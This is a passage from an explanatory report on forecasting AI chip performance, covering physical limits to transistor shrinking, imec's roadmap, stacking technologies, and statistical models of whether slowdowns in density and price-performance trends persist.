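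Software and storage can also change the result. In a test by WEKA and Nebius, a server with eight B300s ran real coding sessions for eight hours. Adding shared storage for the KV cache raised its output 3.7-fold because the chips no longer had to recompute so much of each conversation. Artificial Analysis, which runs a benchmark of agentic inference, likewise attributes much of the difference between systems to caching, scheduling and memory arrangement.

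Peak FLOP/s remains a reasonable basis for forecasting training, provided the forecaster also estimates the share of peak that training runs will reach. For inference, comparing two chips by peak FLOP/s can be wrong by a factor of ten, so a forecast of how many AI systems a given stock of chips can run needs separate assumptions about memory, connections and the length of conversations.

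## How much further transistors can shrink or be stacked

On 2 nm processes, the newest in volume production, the centres of neighbouring transistor gates are about 48 nm apart, or roughly the width of 200 silicon atoms. Transistors are still far larger than atoms, but density growth has already slowed because their parts and the wires between them stop working well before they reach atomic size.

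### What the published size limits apply to

Estimates of the smallest possible transistor differ partly because they refer to different parts of it. Epoch AI collected the first four limits in the table. The channel thickness comes from Intel's experiments. The last two come from the first white papers of the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), as reported in Design & Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024*. The IRDS is a forecast that chip engineers compile through the professional association IEEE.

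| Dimension | Limit | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gate length, any silicon transistor | 0.5 nm | Spacing of the silicon crystal |
| Width of a fin (a raised channel) | 0.7 nm | A 2020 prototype with a fin one molecular layer thick |
| Insulator under the gate | 1.3 nm | 0.7 nm of ideal oxide, plus 0.6 nm for rough surfaces |
| Gate length, conventional transistor | 3 nm | A 2010 estimate |
| Thickness of a silicon channel | 3–4 nm | Thinner silicon brings little benefit |
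| Gate length in volume production | 12 nm | The gate loses control of shorter channels |
| Distance from gate to gate (gate pitch) | 24 nm | Room for an 11 nm metal contact |

A limit on the size of one part of a transistor is a poor guide to the limit on density. Each 48 nm of gate pitch must fit a gate, a metal contact and insulating spacers. If engineers shorten a 12 nm gate to 3 nm without changing anything else, the pitch falls to 39 nm and density rises by only 23%. These physical limits also can't be compared with node names, although Epoch AI's GPU forecast used 0.7 nm to make that comparison. Current plans for the "0.7 nm" node put gates 42 nm apart.

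A shorter channel also has to be thinner, or current leaks through the part farthest from the gate. imec, a Belgian research centre that develops manufacturing technology with the major chipmakers, warns in *The Si-based logic scaling roadmap* that current through a switched-on transistor drops sharply in silicon thinner than 10 nm. Intel's results suggest that silicon remains useful somewhat below that. Intel built working transistors with 6 nm gates and silicon as thin as 1.5 nm, but Semiconductor Digest reports that thinning the channel below 4 nm hardly improved the gate's control. Below 3 nm, according to Lammers, electrons scattered off the surfaces and the channel conducted less well. imec proposes replacing silicon with materials that form sheets less than a nanometre thick and conduct better than silicon at that thickness.

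### Tunnelling and thermal noise

Electrons behave partly like waves, which extend a short way into a barrier, so some electrons get through if the barrier is thin enough. The chance of this "tunnelling" rises exponentially as the barrier gets thinner. Leakage through a silicon-oxide insulator increases about tenfold for every 0.2 nm removed. Engineers reduced this leakage by switching to materials that could be thicker and still let the gate control the channel. Leakage along the channel is harder to prevent. When a gate is only a few nanometres long, electrons can tunnel from one end of the channel to the other while the transistor is off.

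Thermal noise sets a separate limit. Heat makes electrons move at random, so the voltage on a circuit fluctuates even when nothing is switching. The typical size of the fluctuation depends on capacitance:

**noise voltage = √(Boltzmann's constant × temperature ÷ capacitance)**

At room temperature, a circuit with a capacitance of 10 attofarads (10⁻¹⁷ farads) has about 20 millivolts of noise. If it runs at 0.7 volts and misreads a signal when noise reaches half that voltage, errors will practically never happen. With a tenth of the capacitance, the noise rises to 64 millivolts, and the circuit would misread about one signal in 40 million, or 25 a second at a billion readings a second. Lowering the voltage would make such errors start at a larger capacitance, but Tom's Hardware's *Imec Reveals Sub-1nm Transistor Roadmap, 3D-Stacked CMOS 2.0 Plans* notes that operating voltages have stayed at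 0.7 volts or above. Leakage keeps the voltage from falling, so it also keeps chips away from the noise limit.

### Random errors in lithography

Chipmakers print the finest patterns with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose photons land at random positions. The photons set off the chemical changes that form the pattern in a light-sensitive coating called resist. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2022 Edition Lithography* cites a dose of 60 millijoules per square centimetre for printing small holes, or about 41 photons per square nanometre. At that dose, a 12 nm square receives about 5,900 photons, with a typical random variation of 1.3%, and an 8 nm square receives about 2,600, with a variation of 2%. The resist absorbs only some of these photons.

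Even percentages that small matter, because a chip has billions of features and a single missing hole or broken line can disable a circuit. IEEE's experts found such defects far more common than a normal distribution predicts. Keeping the number of photons per feature constant requires about 50% more light for each 20% reduction in width. More light requires slower exposures or more powerful machines, and both raise costs.

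Better optics can print finer lines but do not remove the randomness. New "High-NA" EUV machines can resolve 8 nm lines in one exposure, and Intel accepted the first commercial model in December 2025. IBM Research's *IBM demonstrates High NA EUV process capability* (2026) describes the technology as on track for processes beyond 2 nm and lists reducing random defects among the problems its researchers are working on.

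### Wire resistance and heat

A wire's resistance rises as its cross-section shrinks. Cutting both width and height by a third raises resistance per unit length to 2.25 times its original value. In very thin copper wires it rises even more, because electrons normally travel about 40 nm between collisions, and in a narrower wire they often hit the sides first. The lining that stops copper from spreading into the insulator also takes up a larger share of a thinner wire. Chipmakers are therefore testing other metals, one of the subjects covered in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* (Wong, Koch and Chiang, 2026).

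Heat limits how much of the extra density a chip can use. If Rubin draws 1,800 to 2,300 watts, as trade reports suggest, its two main dies have to shed up to 1.1 to 1.4 watts per square millimetre. Doubling density at the same voltage and clock speed raises the heat per square millimetre by about 40%. *CMOS goes 3D* (van Gerven, 2024) reports that Julien Ryckaert, imec's head of logic technology, thinks it is getting harder both to bring power into a chip and to remove the heat.

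### imec's roadmap to 2038

Logic circuits consist of standard cells, small blocks that each perform a simple function. Gate pitch largely determines a cell's width, so gate pitch times cell height gives a measure of area. The 2 nm row comes from *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026), and the other dimensions come from *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* (Shilov, 2026).

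| Node | Planned year | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Density gain | Density relative to N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2025–26 | 48 | 132 | – | 1.0× |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 1.22× | 1.2× |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 | 98 | 1.26× | 1.5× |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 | 80 | 1.23× | 1.9× |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 | 64 | 1.25× | 2.4× |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 1.38× | 3.2× |

The first step is consistent with TSMC's plan for a 23% gain in logic density at A14. Over the whole period, logic density grows 0.04 OOM a year, doubling in a little over seven years. That is about half the rate from the A100 to Rubin. The gain for the whole chip would be even smaller if on-chip memory keeps shrinking more slowly than logic.

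More than four-fifths of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, comes from shorter cells. TrendForce's *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038* (2026) explains that gate pitch approaches its practical limit after A10. Engineers can shorten cells by using finer wires, moving power lines out of the way, and stacking transistors.

### Nanosheets and backside power

In the fin transistors of earlier processes, the gate touches the channel on three sides. N2 and Intel's 18A use nanosheets, thin horizontal strips of silicon with the gate wrapped around all four sides. This "gate-all-around" design leaks less, so the gate can be shorter. It adds little density by itself, which helps explain TSMC's small gain at N2. imec plans to extend nanosheets to A10 with the forksheet, which has an insulating wall between neighbouring transistors so they can sit closer together. imec expected the original forksheet to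 shrink cells by 20%.

Backside power delivery moves the power lines to the underside of the chip. In a conventional chip, power reaches the transistors through 15 or more layers of wiring, where the power lines take up space that signals could use. Semiconductor Engineering's *IEDM* gives an example in which a path through the back reduces resistance from about 300 ohms to 5. At a current of 0.1 milliamps, the voltage would drop by 30 millivolts on the conventional path, about 4% of a 0.7-volt supply, and by 0.5 millivolts on the backside path.

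Estimates of how much area backside power saves vary. Semiconductor Engineering's *Backside Power Delivery Creates Fab Tool, Thermal Dissipation Barriers* quotes 5 to 15% less core area, along with clock speeds 2 to 6% higher. Samsung found a saving of up to 19%, according to New Electronics' *The only way is up…..and down*. Shaji, Zhu and colleagues (2023) say backside power cuts a cell's height from six wiring tracks to four, which would raise cell density by half. TSMC's planned gain of 7 to 10% for A16, its first process with backside power, is near the bottom of this range. Chipmakers can move the power lines only once, so this is another one-off gain.

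Manufacturers have to thin the wafer to less than a micrometre to reach the transistors from below. The silicon they remove used to spread heat sideways from busy parts of the chip, and the heat now has to escape through layers of wiring and insulation. The technology has also arrived late. *PowerVia Test Shows Industry-Leading Performance* said that Intel would introduce it in the first half of 2024, but it reached volume production with Intel's 18A process in late 2025.

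### Stacking one transistor on another

Logic circuits use two kinds of transistor, one that conducts when the gate voltage is high and one that conducts when it is low. They normally sit side by side with a gap between them. A complementary field-effect transistor (CFET) stacks one on top of the other, which eliminates the gap. Intel's experiments suggest this could shrink logic area by 30 to 50%. imec plans to introduce CFETs at its A7 node. Its A5 cells, planned for 2035–36, would be 35% smaller than its A10 cells, which is within Intel's range but takes two nodes to achieve.

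Researchers have shown that the basic device works. In 2023 Intel reported CFETs with gates 60 nm apart, and in 2024 TSMC reported a working inverter, the simplest logic circuit, with gates 48 nm apart. That matches the gate spacing of chips now in production, but an inverter needs only two transistors, while a leading GPU has hundreds of billions.

Smaller CFETs would not automatically be faster. imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs* describes simulations of a ring of 15 inverters, a standard test in which the frequency of a circulating signal indicates transistor speed. As cells get shorter, the channels get narrower and carry less current, while unwanted capacitance increases. At A7, engineers have to reduce the capacitance around the gate just to match N2's speed. A5 also needs a forksheet wall and a different gate shape. For A3, imec would cut the two channels along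 different directions of the silicon crystal, which raises current by up to 20%. Its researchers have built transistors this way by bonding together two silicon layers grown on separate wafers.

On these plans, CFETs raise peak performance by increasing density, not clock speed. Heat could reduce that gain. If capacitance falls in proportion to a cell's linear size while voltage and clock speed stay the same, a 3.2-fold gain in density by A3 raises power per square millimetre 1.8-fold. Designers would have to cool the chip better, slow it down or leave more of it idle. imec is considering an insulating layer that conducts heat well, but has not yet built it into its CFETs.

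### Chips built in layers

A chip could also have several complete layers of circuits. The 2022 IRDS expected two tiers of transistors in 2031, four in 2034 and six in 2037. Six tiers would put six times as many transistors on each square millimetre, a gain far larger than imec expects from smaller cells. But if each tier gave off as much heat as Rubin, the chip would have to shed 7 to 8 watts per square millimetre, and the lower tiers would not touch a cooler directly.

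Defects are another obstacle. With one defect per 10 square centimetres, 44% of H100-sized dies have none. If a manufacturer builds a second layer directly on the first, both must be free of defects, so the share falls to 19%, and with four layers it falls to 4%. Switching off faulty parts would save many of these chips, but IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2023 Update Lithography & Patterning* (2023) still calculates that defects per EUV exposure would have to fall about tenfold with each node, while the current improvement is 20% or less.

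Manufacturers can avoid some of these losses by making layers separately and bonding them. After 2030, imec's CMOS 2.0 would put dense logic, memory and power management on different layers, each made with the most suitable process. This would help most with memory. In WikiChip Fuse's hypothetical 3 nm chip, moving the memory to another layer would shrink the footprint by almost 30%. Memory also produces less heat than arithmetic circuits, because only a small part of it is active at a time. But moving it would leave the total area of silicon about the same, so the cost per transistor might not fall.

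imec also plans to put memory in the base layer that connects a chip's dies. Its density there would rise from about 40 megabits per square millimetre at N2 to 300 at A2, the node after A3. At that density, the area under Rubin's two main dies could hold about 61 gigabytes, three-quarters of the H100's entire off-chip memory.

Building layers directly on top of one another would allow much denser connections, but making silicon transistors normally requires temperatures around 1,000 °C, which would ruin the layer below. *New '3D' Computer Chips Could Extend Moore's Law, Study Shows* (Nield, June 2026) describes a way to avoid this. Qing Cao's team at the University of Illinois did the high-temperature steps first, on thin, flexible sheets of silicon, and then applied the sheets to the chip at under 200 °C. They made three layers with working logic and a memory cell whose six transistors were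 spread across all three. This could help where ordinary shrinking has nearly stopped, but the circuits need higher voltages than normal chips. Switching energy rises with the square of voltage, so doubling the voltage would quadruple the heat from each switch, and stacked layers are already harder to cool.

### Why the predicted end of shrinking keeps moving

Industry roadmaps have repeatedly pushed back the predicted date when transistors will stop shrinking. The first row in the table comes from Physics Today's *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (2016), which covers the roadmap that preceded the IRDS. Half-pitch is half the distance between the centres of neighbouring wires.

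| Roadmap | Expected end of shrinking | Final dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 edition of the predecessor | 2021 | – |
| First IRDS white papers (2016 edition) | 2024 | 24 nm gate pitch |
| 2022 IRDS | 2028 | 8 nm half-pitch |
| Later IRDS edition | 2034 | 7 nm half-pitch |

The later edition moved the 8 nm half-pitch from 2028 to 2033 and added a 7 nm half-pitch one year after that. imec's dates have slipped too. Tom's Hardware's *Imec Presents Sub-1nm Process and Transistor Roadmap Until 2036* listed A2, the final node on imec's roadmap, for 2036. The 2025 version of the roadmap, covered by PC Gamer's *New chip industry roadmap*, moved A2 to 2039, and the 2026 version moved it to 2041. The 2026 version also delayed A7 from 2031 to 2033.

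One reading of the later end dates is that progress has stalled. Shrinking will last longer mainly because it has become slower, not because transistors will become smaller than engineers once expected. The 2016 white papers projected that gate pitch would level off at 24 nm, half of N2's pitch, whereas imec now expects 39 nm in 2038. Wong and colleagues similarly write that improvements in density, power and cost have "slowed to a crawl" despite massive research efforts.

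The other reading is that chipmakers found cheaper ways to increase density and no longer needed finer wires so soon. The IRDS team attributes the delay partly to better cell layouts and advanced packaging, and notes that backside power shrinks a cell without shrinking any of its smallest features. The machines for printing 8 nm lines already exist, so waiting for equipment does not fully explain the five-year delay. Similarly, when EUV arrived years late, manufacturers had been printing fine patterns through repeated exposures with older light sources. Wccftech adds that chiplets have made new nodes less urgent. Chiplets can explain why companies tolerate a delay, but they add silicon area rather than density, so they don't make up for the lost density.

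Other methods of raising density have only partly replaced finer wires. The 2022 IRDS projected that smaller gate and wire pitches alone would raise logic density 1.34-fold between 2025 and 2028. On imec's current figures, the same two pitches give only a 1.12-fold increase from N2 to A14, and reducing the cell height from 6 wiring tracks to 5.5 brings the total to 1.22-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the shorter cell makes up about half of the shortfall. A forecast based only on the delay in half-pitch would therefore overestimate the loss of density, but one that assumed full replacement would miss a real slowdown.

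Delays of this size change a density forecast only modestly. If A7's cells have the same dimensions as before, moving the node from 2031 to 2033 reduces expected growth after N2 from 0.046 to 0.034 OOM a year, which lowers a ten-year forecast by a factor of 1.3. The forecast depends much more on whether manufacturers can build and cool several tiers of logic, since six tiers would fit six times as many transistors into each square millimetre of footprint.

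## Whether slowdowns in technology trends last

Between the A100 and Rubin, transistor density on NVIDIA's leading GPUs grew by about 0.08 orders of magnitude a year, roughly half the rate of a doubling every two years. These six slow years could be due to bad luck, a permanent slowdown, a lull before the next advance or the approach to a limit, and each explanation leads to a different forecast.

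### What each explanation implies

Suppose density doubled every two years for decades, then every four years for the past five years. If the slow years are noise around a fixed exponential trend, density should return to that trend. To do so within ten years, it would have to grow faster than usual, rising 76-fold. In a milder version, growth returns to its old rate but density never makes up the shortfall, so it rises 32-fold over the same period.

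If growth has shifted permanently to the lower rate, which statisticians call a structural break, density rises only 5.7-fold. If technology advances in waves, the slow years are a pause. If each wave raises density tenfold in six years and three flat years follow, any ten-year period contains one full cycle and one extra year, so density rises 10- to 15-fold.

Growth could also be slowing because density is near a ceiling. The usual model is a logistic curve, or S-curve, which has this growth rate:

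**growth rate = initial growth rate × (1 − density ÷ ceiling)**

If growth has fallen to half its initial rate, density has already reached half its ceiling and can at most double.

| Explanation | What happens next | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Noise around a fixed line | Fast growth until density is back on the line | 76× |
| Noise, with lost ground staying lost | Doubling every two years | 32× |
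| Pause between waves | A tenfold rise and a flat spell | 10–15× |
| Lasting break | Doubling every four years | 5.7× |
| Top of an S-curve | Less than one more doubling | 1.9× |

The highest of these forecasts is about 40 times the lowest, although all of them start from much the same history.

### Waves in Intel's chip density

In *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, Burg and Ausubel (2021) make the most detailed argument that transistor density grows in waves. They recorded the densest chip of each year from 1959 to 2013, using early integrated circuits from Fairchild Semiconductor and later processors from Intel. They left out less dense chips because early records cover only the top products and chips made on older processes would obscure what the newest process could do.

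In these data, transistors per chip doubled every 14 months at first and every 25 months later, close to Moore's figures of 1965 and 1975. Density grew more slowly because chip area also grew, doubling every 8.3 years. Density doubled every 17 months until the early 1970s and every 33 months after that (0.11 orders of magnitude a year). The recent growth of GPU density is only about a quarter slower than this later rate, a smaller gap than when it is compared with a two-year doubling.

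Burg and Ausubel then compared this two-rate exponential with sums of logistic waves, each with its own ceiling, speed and midpoint. They scored the models by the corrected Akaike information criterion (AICc), where lower is better. A closer fit lowers the score, and extra parameters raise it.

| Model | Result | AICc |
|---|---|---|
| Two-rate exponential | Doubling every 17 months, then every 33 | −26 |
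| Two waves | Midpoints in 1979 and 2008 | −40 |
| Six waves | Midpoints in 1966, 1972, 1980, 1991, 1999 and 2008 | −46 |

In the two-wave model, each wave takes 9.5 years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. In the six-wave model, density rises at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly changes for at least three. Burg and Ausubel link the waves to particular inventions, such as the silicon gate around 1971 and deep-ultraviolet lithography in the 1990s. They wrote in 2021 that the next wave was due. They also fitted an S-curve through the midpoints of the six waves, which they call a "speculative leap". That curve levels off after one or two more waves.

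The evidence for six waves is weaker than the scores make it look. The model fits 18 parameters, three per wave, to at most 55 data points, one chip per year. AICc adjusts for the number of parameters, but its usual form assumes that each year's deviation from the curve is independent of the previous year's. Burg and Ausubel found that deviations from their exponential were not independent, and every chip since 1999 lies above that curve.

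The flat spells may also come partly from the method. Burg and Ausubel chose starting values for the fit with an algorithm that searched for steep rises followed by several nearly level years and favored level stretches. Their choice of chips matters too. The density of a company's best chip jumps when the company launches a new process and changes little in between, so a record of the densest chips tends to rise in steps. The final S-curve rests on only six points. Three of the ceilings in the published tables lie outside their own confidence intervals, so those three can't be used to determine where density would stop rising.

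The data end in 2013, just before Intel stopped publishing the figures. Burg and Ausubel think unofficial estimates for later chips support their model, but the figures for later processes do not show another wave. The six midpoints are 8.4 years apart on average, so the next would fall around 2016. Intel claimed only a 2.7-fold gain in density between 2014 and 2019. TSMC's gain was about 4.6-fold between 2015 and 2020, also well short of a wave's tenfold gain. NVIDIA's chips became eight times denser between 2017 and 2026, which is close to the average pace of the wave model. But each new generation was at least 1.3 times as dense as the last, so there was no obvious flat period either.

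### A random walk with drift

Deviations that persist for years do not have to be waves. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, model the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift:

**log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + random shock**

In a random walk with drift, costs change each year by an average amount, called the drift, plus a random shock. Each shock permanently changes the level, whereas a bad year has no effect on later years if costs follow a fixed trend line. Costs in a random walk can therefore stay above or below a straight line for a decade by chance, which can look like waves. Burg and Ausubel did not compare their waves with a random walk.

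To make a forecast, Farmer and Lafond average the last *m* yearly changes and extend that rate for *τ* years. If *K* is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, the error in the forecast has this variance:

**variance of error = *K*² × (*τ* + *τ*² ÷ *m*)**

The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from estimating the drift from limited data. It grows with the square of *τ* because an error in the yearly rate affects every year of the forecast.

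Farmer and Lafond have 38 years of data on the price of a transistor, which give 37 yearly changes. The natural logarithm of the price fell by an average of 0.50 a year, or 39%, and the standard deviation of the yearly changes, *K*, was 0.24. Extending that trend for ten years makes transistors 148 times cheaper. The standard deviation of the error in the log price is 0.24 × √(10 + 100 ÷ 37) = 0.86, so the true price would typically be within a factor of 2.4 of the forecast. The error is larger when the trend is estimated from fewer years.

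| Yearly changes used | Typical error, independent shocks | Typical error, correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.7× | 5.5× |
| 10 | 2.9× | 4.2× |
| 37 | 2.4× | 3.2× |

The last column allows for runs of slow years. Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies, including memory chips, polystyrene and Japanese beer. They repeatedly picked a past date, made a forecast from the data up to then, and compared it with what happened. In more than 6,000 forecasts of up to 20 years, the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. The model matched the size of these errors when 63% of each shock carried over into the following year's change.

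Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors kept falling as they lengthened the record from 4 years to 16, the longest they could test on a reasonable number of technologies. If growth rates often changed for good, old data would mislead, and forecasts based on the last few years would have done best. On this evidence, a forecaster should use the whole record and give the last six years no more weight than any other six. Because of the carry-over, one slow year is a sign that only the next will be slow too, and allowing for this improved the forecasts by just a few percent.

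For chips, forecasts differ greatly depending on whether they extrapolate from the whole record or only from recent years. If density doubled every two years for 34 years and then grew by 0.08 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year for six, the average over the whole record would be 0.14 OOM a year. Continuing at that average would raise density 25-fold in the next ten years, compared with 6.3-fold at the rate of the last six years.

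Whether six years of slow growth are surprising depends on how much density growth normally varies from year to year. If density's yearly shocks were as large as those in transistor prices, a fall in growth from 0.15 to 0.08 OOM a year over six years would be only 1.6 standard errors, or 1.2 with the carry-over, which a forecaster could attribute to chance. But density's shocks are probably smaller, because density does not move with demand or profit margins as prices do. If they are half as large, the same fall is 2.5 to 3.3 standard errors, which is too large to explain easily by chance.

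There are other reasons not to apply the average over 53 technologies directly to chips. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the full record, including nuclear power. Dropping them with hindsight removes some of the technologies that stalled. Even among those left, progress more than 11 years ahead tended to be slower than forecast, though few records are long enough to test this. The model also does not include physical limits, and it treats a slowdown with a known cause the same as an unexplained one.

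Data on production would not have helped much. Wright's law holds that costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, so slower growth in output might explain a slowdown. But *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that forecasts from Wright's law were only slightly more accurate than forecasts from time alone. When one method was far off, the other was usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

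### A price-performance slowdown, measured three times

In November 2017, Grace (2017) reported for the research group AI Impacts that the fall in computing prices had slowed sharply. Over the previous couple of decades, computing had become ten times cheaper about every four years. In two recent datasets, the theoretical performance of GPUs as listed on Wikipedia and scores on the PassMark benchmark, the same drop was taking about twelve years.

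Grace called the finding tentative and described the data as a mess. Sources gave conflicting figures for the same hardware, and recent prices were often far lower than the old trend implied, which should not happen if progress had only slowed. Large errors in individual points matter little in long-run charts, which cover ten or more orders of magnitude, but an error of half an order of magnitude can hide all the progress made in a few years.

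Five years later, Epoch AI's study of 470 GPUs seemed to show a milder slowdown. It estimated a doubling time of about 2.5 years (95% confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72), or a tenfold gain in about eight years. Epoch AI considered doubling times below two years or above three implausible for 2006 to 2021.

The estimate depended on which GPUs it covered. The doubling time was 2.95 years for the GPUs with the best price-performance in each month and 2.07 years for 26 models common in machine-learning research. Epoch AI suspected, however, that researchers had simply moved to better GPUs over time. Earlier estimates had ranged from a tenfold gain every five years to one every fifteen. One of them, a doubling time of 1.8 years for a type of 16-bit arithmetic, came from only nine data points.

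Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, adjusted the prices of the same 470 GPUs for inflation and fitted a trend whose slope could change in 2015. They did the same for CPUs, allowing another change in 2005 and using the SPEC benchmarks, which time real programs. Their tables label the rates as percentages, but the units are hundredths of an order of magnitude per year, so the 8.1 they give for recent GPUs means that price-performance rose by 21% a year.

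| Study | Hardware and period | OOMs per year | Years for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace | Computing, earlier decades | 0.25 | 4 |
| Grace | GPUs and CPUs, years before 2017 | 0.08 | 12 |
| Epoch AI | GPUs, 2006–2021 | 0.12 | 8 |
| Coyle and Hampton | The same GPUs, to 2015 | 0.14 | 7 |
| Coyle and Hampton | The same GPUs, from 2015 | 0.08 | 12 |
| Coyle and Hampton | CPUs, 2000–2005 | 0.19 | 5 |
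| Coyle and Hampton | CPUs, 2005–2015 | 0.09 | 11 |
| Coyle and Hampton | CPUs, 2015–2022 | 0.01 | 71 |

The slowdown that Grace reported seemed to shrink when Epoch AI fitted a single line to better data, but it reappeared when Coyle and Hampton allowed the slope to change. Over ten years, the single line gives a 17-fold gain in price-performance, while the rate since 2015 gives a 6.5-fold gain.

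The close match between the first and last estimates for GPUs is probably partly luck. Grace's data stop in 2017, and according to Coyle and Hampton, GPUs were still improving quickly until 2015. They chose 2015 to make their periods about equally long, so their result does not show when the rate changed. The rate probably did change, though, because the 95% interval for the later rate, 0.05 to 0.11 OOM a year, excludes the earlier rate of 0.14.

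Some of the change may have causes other than technology. Coyle and Hampton point to rising demand for computers that suit AI and to pandemic chip shortages, either of which could have raised prices. They also measured GPUs by ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which leaves out tensor cores. The 71-year figure for CPUs depends heavily on one of four benchmarks, on which computing became more expensive after 2015. The other three average 0.04 OOM a year, or a tenfold gain in 26 years, which is still less than half the rate of the previous decade.

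### Research effort behind a steady trend

Steady exponential progress can depend on growing research effort. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of researchers by dividing the total research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers by the average pay of highly educated workers. It assumes that the number of transistors per chip doubled every two years throughout. Estimated research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so under this assumption, growth per unit of effort fell to one-eighteenth of its 1971 level. This research productivity fell by 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years.

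The estimated fall in research productivity depends on which firms' spending is counted. The most conservative measure in the working-paper version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* weights each firm's research spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, and shows productivity falling by a factor of 8. Counting only Intel gives a factor of 347, but that reflects Intel's growth more than the difficulty of research, because the company accounted for 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971. Missing records for early firms would also exaggerate the increase in spending. A real slowdown in transistor growth, on the other hand, would make the fall in productivity steeper.

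These results give a reason to expect slower growth even without a physical limit. To keep doubling the number of transistors every two years, the industry would have to double its research effort about every ten years. If it held effort constant while productivity kept falling at the same yearly rate, the number of transistors would grow about 12-fold in ten years instead of 32-fold. Faster growth in spending could offset some of the slowdown. Burg and Ausubel suggest that demand from AI could create a market large enough to pay for another wave of progress. The spending data end in 2014, before most of the AI boom, so they cannot show whether this has happened.

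### Predictions of the end

Bloom and colleagues remark that people always seem to be talking about Moore's law slowing down. Mark Bohr of Intel joked that its end "is always 10 years away", according to The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*. Industry roadmaps have repeatedly postponed the date when transistors will stop shrinking, and predictions of other limits have also proved wrong.

Optical lithography, which prints circuits with light focused by lenses, is the best-known case of a technology outlasting predictions of its end. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies*, people predicted its end in 1977 and again in 1986, but chipmakers were still using it decades later. SemiWiki describes X-ray lithography as a dead end that companies pursued largely because they assumed optical methods could not get below 250 nm. Chipmakers later used optical methods for processes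 named 14 nm. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, used optical lithography's "unexpectedly long old age" to question whether a technology's life cycle can reveal its limits in advance. Forecasters assume it can when they fit an S-curve.

Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, explains how engineers got around one of these limits. Diffraction blurs light, so a lens can print features only down to about the wavelength divided by 2.8, or 69 nm for the 193 nm light that chipmakers used. This formula is correct for a mask that looks like the finished pattern, but engineers found that they could distort the pattern on the mask so that the blurred image came out in the intended shape. Together with changes in how they lit the mask, this let them use the same light for processes from 45 to 22 nm.

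Optimistic forecasts have also failed. Markov notes that the industry's roadmap predicted 10 GHz processors at the 45 nm node, where real ones ran at 3 to 4 GHz. A 2004 roadmap for quantum computing forecast 50 working quantum bits by 2012. He attributes such errors to relying on solutions that no one had developed yet.

It is also hard to say exactly when Moore's law was right or wrong. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore complained mildly that the name had come to cover almost any industry trend that looks straight on a logarithmic chart. Mollick (2006) finds that the law's actual performance does not justify the praise it receives. Hutcheson, in *Moore's Law*, writes that even the 1965 forecast of 65,000 components came true only "technically". Because the law is so loosely defined, its defenders can answer predictions of its end by switching to whichever measure is still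 growing.

Moore's 1975 revision was more successful. He expected little more from clever circuit design, so he forecast slower growth rather than an end to growth, and the slower pace lasted. In Burg and Ausubel's data, the doubling time for transistors per chip rose from 14 months to 25 and stayed near that level for about four decades. Clock speeds have also not returned to their old growth rate, and nobody has solved the leakage problem that stalled them.

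The current slowdown in density also has known causes that are likely to persist. Memory cells have shrunk little since TSMC's 5 nm process, and the distance between gates is approaching its practical limit. The slowdown therefore looks more like a lasting break in the trend than noise or a pause, even though forecasts based on long records have been the best for the average technology. There is less support for the view that density has reached the top of an S-curve, because engineers have repeatedly found ways around the limits of a particular method, and stacking transistors could still add density after the gates stop moving closer together.

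## Forecasts that built in the slowdown, and how they have fared

Forecasters writing between 2020 and 2023 had heard many engineers say that density growth was slowing, and they had to estimate how that would affect computing performance. NVIDIA's chips now allow a rough check of those forecasts. Between the A100 in 2020 and Rubin in 2026, transistor density rose 3.1-fold and 16-bit tensor performance rose 13-fold.

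The most explicit of these forecasts is a model of GPU performance that Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu built for Epoch AI in 2022. It assumes that transistors keep shrinking at their usual pace until they reach a physical limit, and then stop.

### Epoch AI's model, step by step

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu used data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 to predict peak FP32 performance without tensor cores. They kept six of 21 candidate features, choosing those that correlated with performance, changed steadily over time and had a clear mechanism for raising performance. The six were the number of cores, process size (the node name in nanometres), clock speed, memory size, memory clock and memory bandwidth.

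They then compared combinations of these features with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra variables. Cores and process size together scored better than all six features, and gave this equation:

**log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.919 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.397 × log₁₀(process size)**

Doubling the number of cores multiplies predicted performance by 1.89, and halving the process size multiplies it by 1.32. The H100 has 132 active multiprocessors with 128 small cores each, or 16,896 cores, and TSMC makes it on a 4 nm process. For those inputs, the equation predicts about 50 teraFLOP/s. The chip's actual performance is 67 teraFLOP/s, about 30% higher. For the A100, the equation predicts 18 teraFLOP/s and the actual figure is 19.5.

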